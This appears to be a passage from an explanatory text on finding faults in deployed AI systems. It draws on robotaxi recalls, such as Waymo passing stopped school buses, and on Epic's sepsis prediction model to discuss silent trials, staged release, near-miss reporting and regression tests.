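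Testers could easily have missed this failure. A simulation that ends when the car hits the pedestrian, like the simple cycle described in the last section, stops before the failure begins. The test needs to continue until the car reaches a safe final state, and it needs a dummy that can end up beside, in front of or under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so road testing was unlikely to find the problem before the crash.

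A Waymo recall from November 2026 concerns another handover between parts of the system. On 8 May, a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line (TecnoAndroid, *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*). *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that something then briefly hid the officer from view and the car was in a collision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car evidently had to keep obeying the signal after the officer was out of sight, as well as recognise it. Only a test on a sequence of images, with the officer hidden partway through, could reveal this failure.

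### A wrong answer from the remote assistant

Human backup is supposed to catch what the software can't handle. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, it turned a safe decision into an unsafe one. The sequence below follows NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and both stop arms extended.
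2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three other cars passed the bus.
4. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals.
5. A fourth car passed the bus.
6. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The incident happened in daylight and clear weather, so an unusually difficult scene doesn't explain the assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which could be the video the assistant saw, the wording of the question, time pressure or inattention.

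A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes" because it sends the car past children getting on a bus, rather than delaying an empty car by a minute. A safer design could let the car move after a "No" only if its own cameras no longer see a stop arm or a second assistant agrees. Suppose cars ask for help at 1 in 100 stopped buses and assistants wrongly answer "No" 1 time in 100. The cars would then pass 1 bus in 10,000 illegally for this reason alone. A second assistant would reduce this to 1 in a million if the two made independent mistakes, but both would be looking at the same video and could misread it in the same way.

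A company would have to test the assistant and the car together to find the weakness before release. It could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal work and count how many they get wrong. It could also feed wrong answers to the car in simulation, a form of fault injection, and check whether the car acts on them.

The Uber car that crashed in Tempe had a human backup operator. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. A more reliable system can therefore make its human backup less attentive, so a safety case that multiplies the software's failure rate by an alert driver's would be too optimistic.

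### A repair that did not hold

The incident with the bus in Austin was one of many. Waymo's cars had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had caused no known trouble of this kind. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and this activated a fault in the unchanged feature. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on to clear the road.

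| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traces to this behaviour: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
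| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

In one of the incidents, according to NHTSA (2025), a car stopped at a school bus, then steered around its front, past the crossing arm and near children getting off. It then drove along the other side of the bus, past the extended stop arm.

Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, but school districts counted more incidents. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA mentions 19 that the Austin district had documented. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of the six happened before August, the new prediction method can't have caused that incident.

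Incidents continued after the fix. Austin officials told CBS News about a 20th citation, issued after Waymo said it had solved the problem (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*), and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five later violations. When NHTSA opened the query, it said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix.

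The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. About nine weeks passed between the broad release and the fix, and about fifty between the fix and the query. Even leaving out school holidays, a fix that cut weekly incidents by two thirds could still leave most of them in the later period, and fleet growth could also have added to the later count. But Waymo had reported the defect as repaired in every car, and a fix that works only part of the time is a poor result when children crossing the road are at risk.

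The cause of the later incidents is still unknown. The fix may have been incomplete, or the cars may have passed buses for other reasons, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Waymo told Reuters it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because a police officer or a camera has to record the car, and few school buses run in summer.

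A second Waymo repair had similar problems. Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. It paused freeway rides in several cities and recalled the fleet in June. TecnoAndroid reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November.

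Two days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country, and on 20 November it was still working on a remedy. It reports no collisions or injuries from these events.

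Cars with identical software tend to repeat an error wherever they meet the same traffic cones, so seven cars making the same mistake on the same day are not seven independent failures. Counting each event separately can make the fault look more widespread than it is, while including a long driving record from other roads can make it look rarer.

Software repairs also fail in systems without AI. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query into a Ford recall for rear-view cameras that could freeze on an old image, after five owners complained that the update hadn't stopped the freezing. Ford's engineers had to restore a fixed function, whereas Waymo's had to change a decision that depends on predictions about other road users, so their fix could fail in more ways.

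### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

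Researchers applied Epic's sepsis prediction model to 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

Epic had reported a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's figures were 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team measured 0.63. Some of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis, because Epic had trained the model largely on billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it.

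Timing was also a problem. The model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. An ordinary accuracy test counts an alarm as a success even if it comes too late, after treatment has begun. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 both triggered an alarm and had not received antibiotics in time. In a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*, researchers at the same university counted only scores from before doctors had recognised the illness, and the AUC fell to about chance level.

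Epic released a revised model in 2022, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data. Independent validation of the original model at a few hospitals before its release would probably have revealed both problems, if it had counted only alarms that came early enough to help.

### Silent trials and staged release

Operators use several methods to find such problems before they cause harm. Most of the published evidence on whether these methods work comes from hospitals. For robotaxis, the evidence is mainly recall reports, which describe problems the methods missed and rarely mention those they caught.

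In a silent trial, the new system runs alongside the existing one and receives the same inputs, but nobody acts on its output. A carmaker could install a retrained pedestrian detector in its fleet without connecting it to the brakes, and have people review every image in which it disagrees with the old one. If both detectors miss the same pedestrian, the reviewers won't see the image, so the team also has to label a random sample of images.

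A children's hospital in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child's kidney is obstructed. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, even though the model came from the same hospital. The researchers found differences between the training data and current patients and images, and could correct for them before any doctor relied on the model. This is a single case, but it shows that testing on stored data can miss a large drop in performance.

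A silent trial can't measure what happens when people respond to the system. Measuring that requires providing the system's output for some patients or drivers and withholding it for others. Tarabichi and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model this way in an emergency department in Cleveland, showing the alerts to staff for about half of 598 patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. A model that ranks patients poorly in one hospital can apparently still speed up treatment in another, at least in a department where staff have a plan for responding to it.

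In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets new software first. Waymo took about four weeks to go from the first release in August 2025 to broad deployment, and the first known school-bus event came about a week later. The early group may not have driven enough to reveal the problem. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week, so 5% of the fleet would have covered 400,000 miles in four weeks. By the rule of three, a clean record over that distance rules out only problems more frequent than about one in 133,000 miles. Most of those miles would also have been nowhere near a stopped school bus.

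A company can improve on this by choosing where the first cars go. Sending them past schools at drop-off time, with a safety driver on board in case the software failed, would have produced many more encounters with buses. The company would need to reweight the results to estimate a failure rate, but that hardly matters when the aim is to find new faults.

### Reports of near misses

Waymo's field monitoring detected the event of 22 September, which caused no crash and led to no citation. Engineers noticed in October that such events were increasing, and they had deployed the first fix by 5 November, six weeks after the first event. That is quick for a recall, and the fix would have taken much longer if the company had waited for a collision.

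Outside reports also mattered. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing a stop arm, so the district could count violations without relying on Waymo. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, which doesn't cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. Regulators relying on crash reports alone would not have learned of the problem until a car hit someone.

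Aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s, and safety specialists widely credit them with exposing hazards early. There is little controlled evidence that the reports reduce accidents, partly because airlines introduced them alongside many other improvements. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since it can rise because more things go wrong or because more people report them.

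### Detecting changed conditions

A fault can also appear when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 brought hospitals many patients whose fever and breathing problems resembled sepsis. Researchers who compared 24 US hospitals before and during the first wave found that the share of patients who triggered Epic's sepsis alarm on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alarm off that April because so many alerts were false.

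Counting alarms is easy because it needs no diagnosis, and it can reveal a change within days. The change could mean that the model has got worse or that the patients are sicker, so someone still has to examine a sample. For the pedestrian detector, engineers could track the number of pedestrians reported per mile, the detector's confidence scores, and how often a second sensor disagrees. A sudden fall in detections on a familiar route might be due to a dirty lens, a software error, or fewer pedestrians during a school holiday.

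These checks work best for gradual or widespread changes. They would have helped little in San Antonio, where the first car to encounter the changed conditions failed. For rare hazards, operators have to list the changes that expansion will bring, such as flash floods in a new city, and test for them before carrying passengers there.

### Regression tests built from incidents

After an incident, engineers usually turn the recording into a regression test that every later version of the software must pass. Uber did this after the Tempe crash, replaying the sensor data through revised software. It reported to the NTSB that the new version correctly identified Herzberg and predicted her path about 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough to stop. Uber ran the simulation itself, but it is a fair check that those particular faults were gone.

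Waymo validated its school-bus fix before releasing it, but a test built from one failure can miss another that has the same outcome and a largely unrelated cause. A test built from the September event would confirm that a car no longer drives on because its software has classified it as blocking the bus. That test would not include a remote assistant who answers "No".

Testers can guard against this by testing for the outcome. For example, they could require that the car never pass a bus while its stop arm is out, whatever the reason, and test this across thousands of variations of traffic, bus position, hidden signals and wrong answers from assistants. They would need to repeat every test whenever any part of the system changes, even one that seems unrelated to buses, because the original fault came from an update to how the cars predict other road users' movements.
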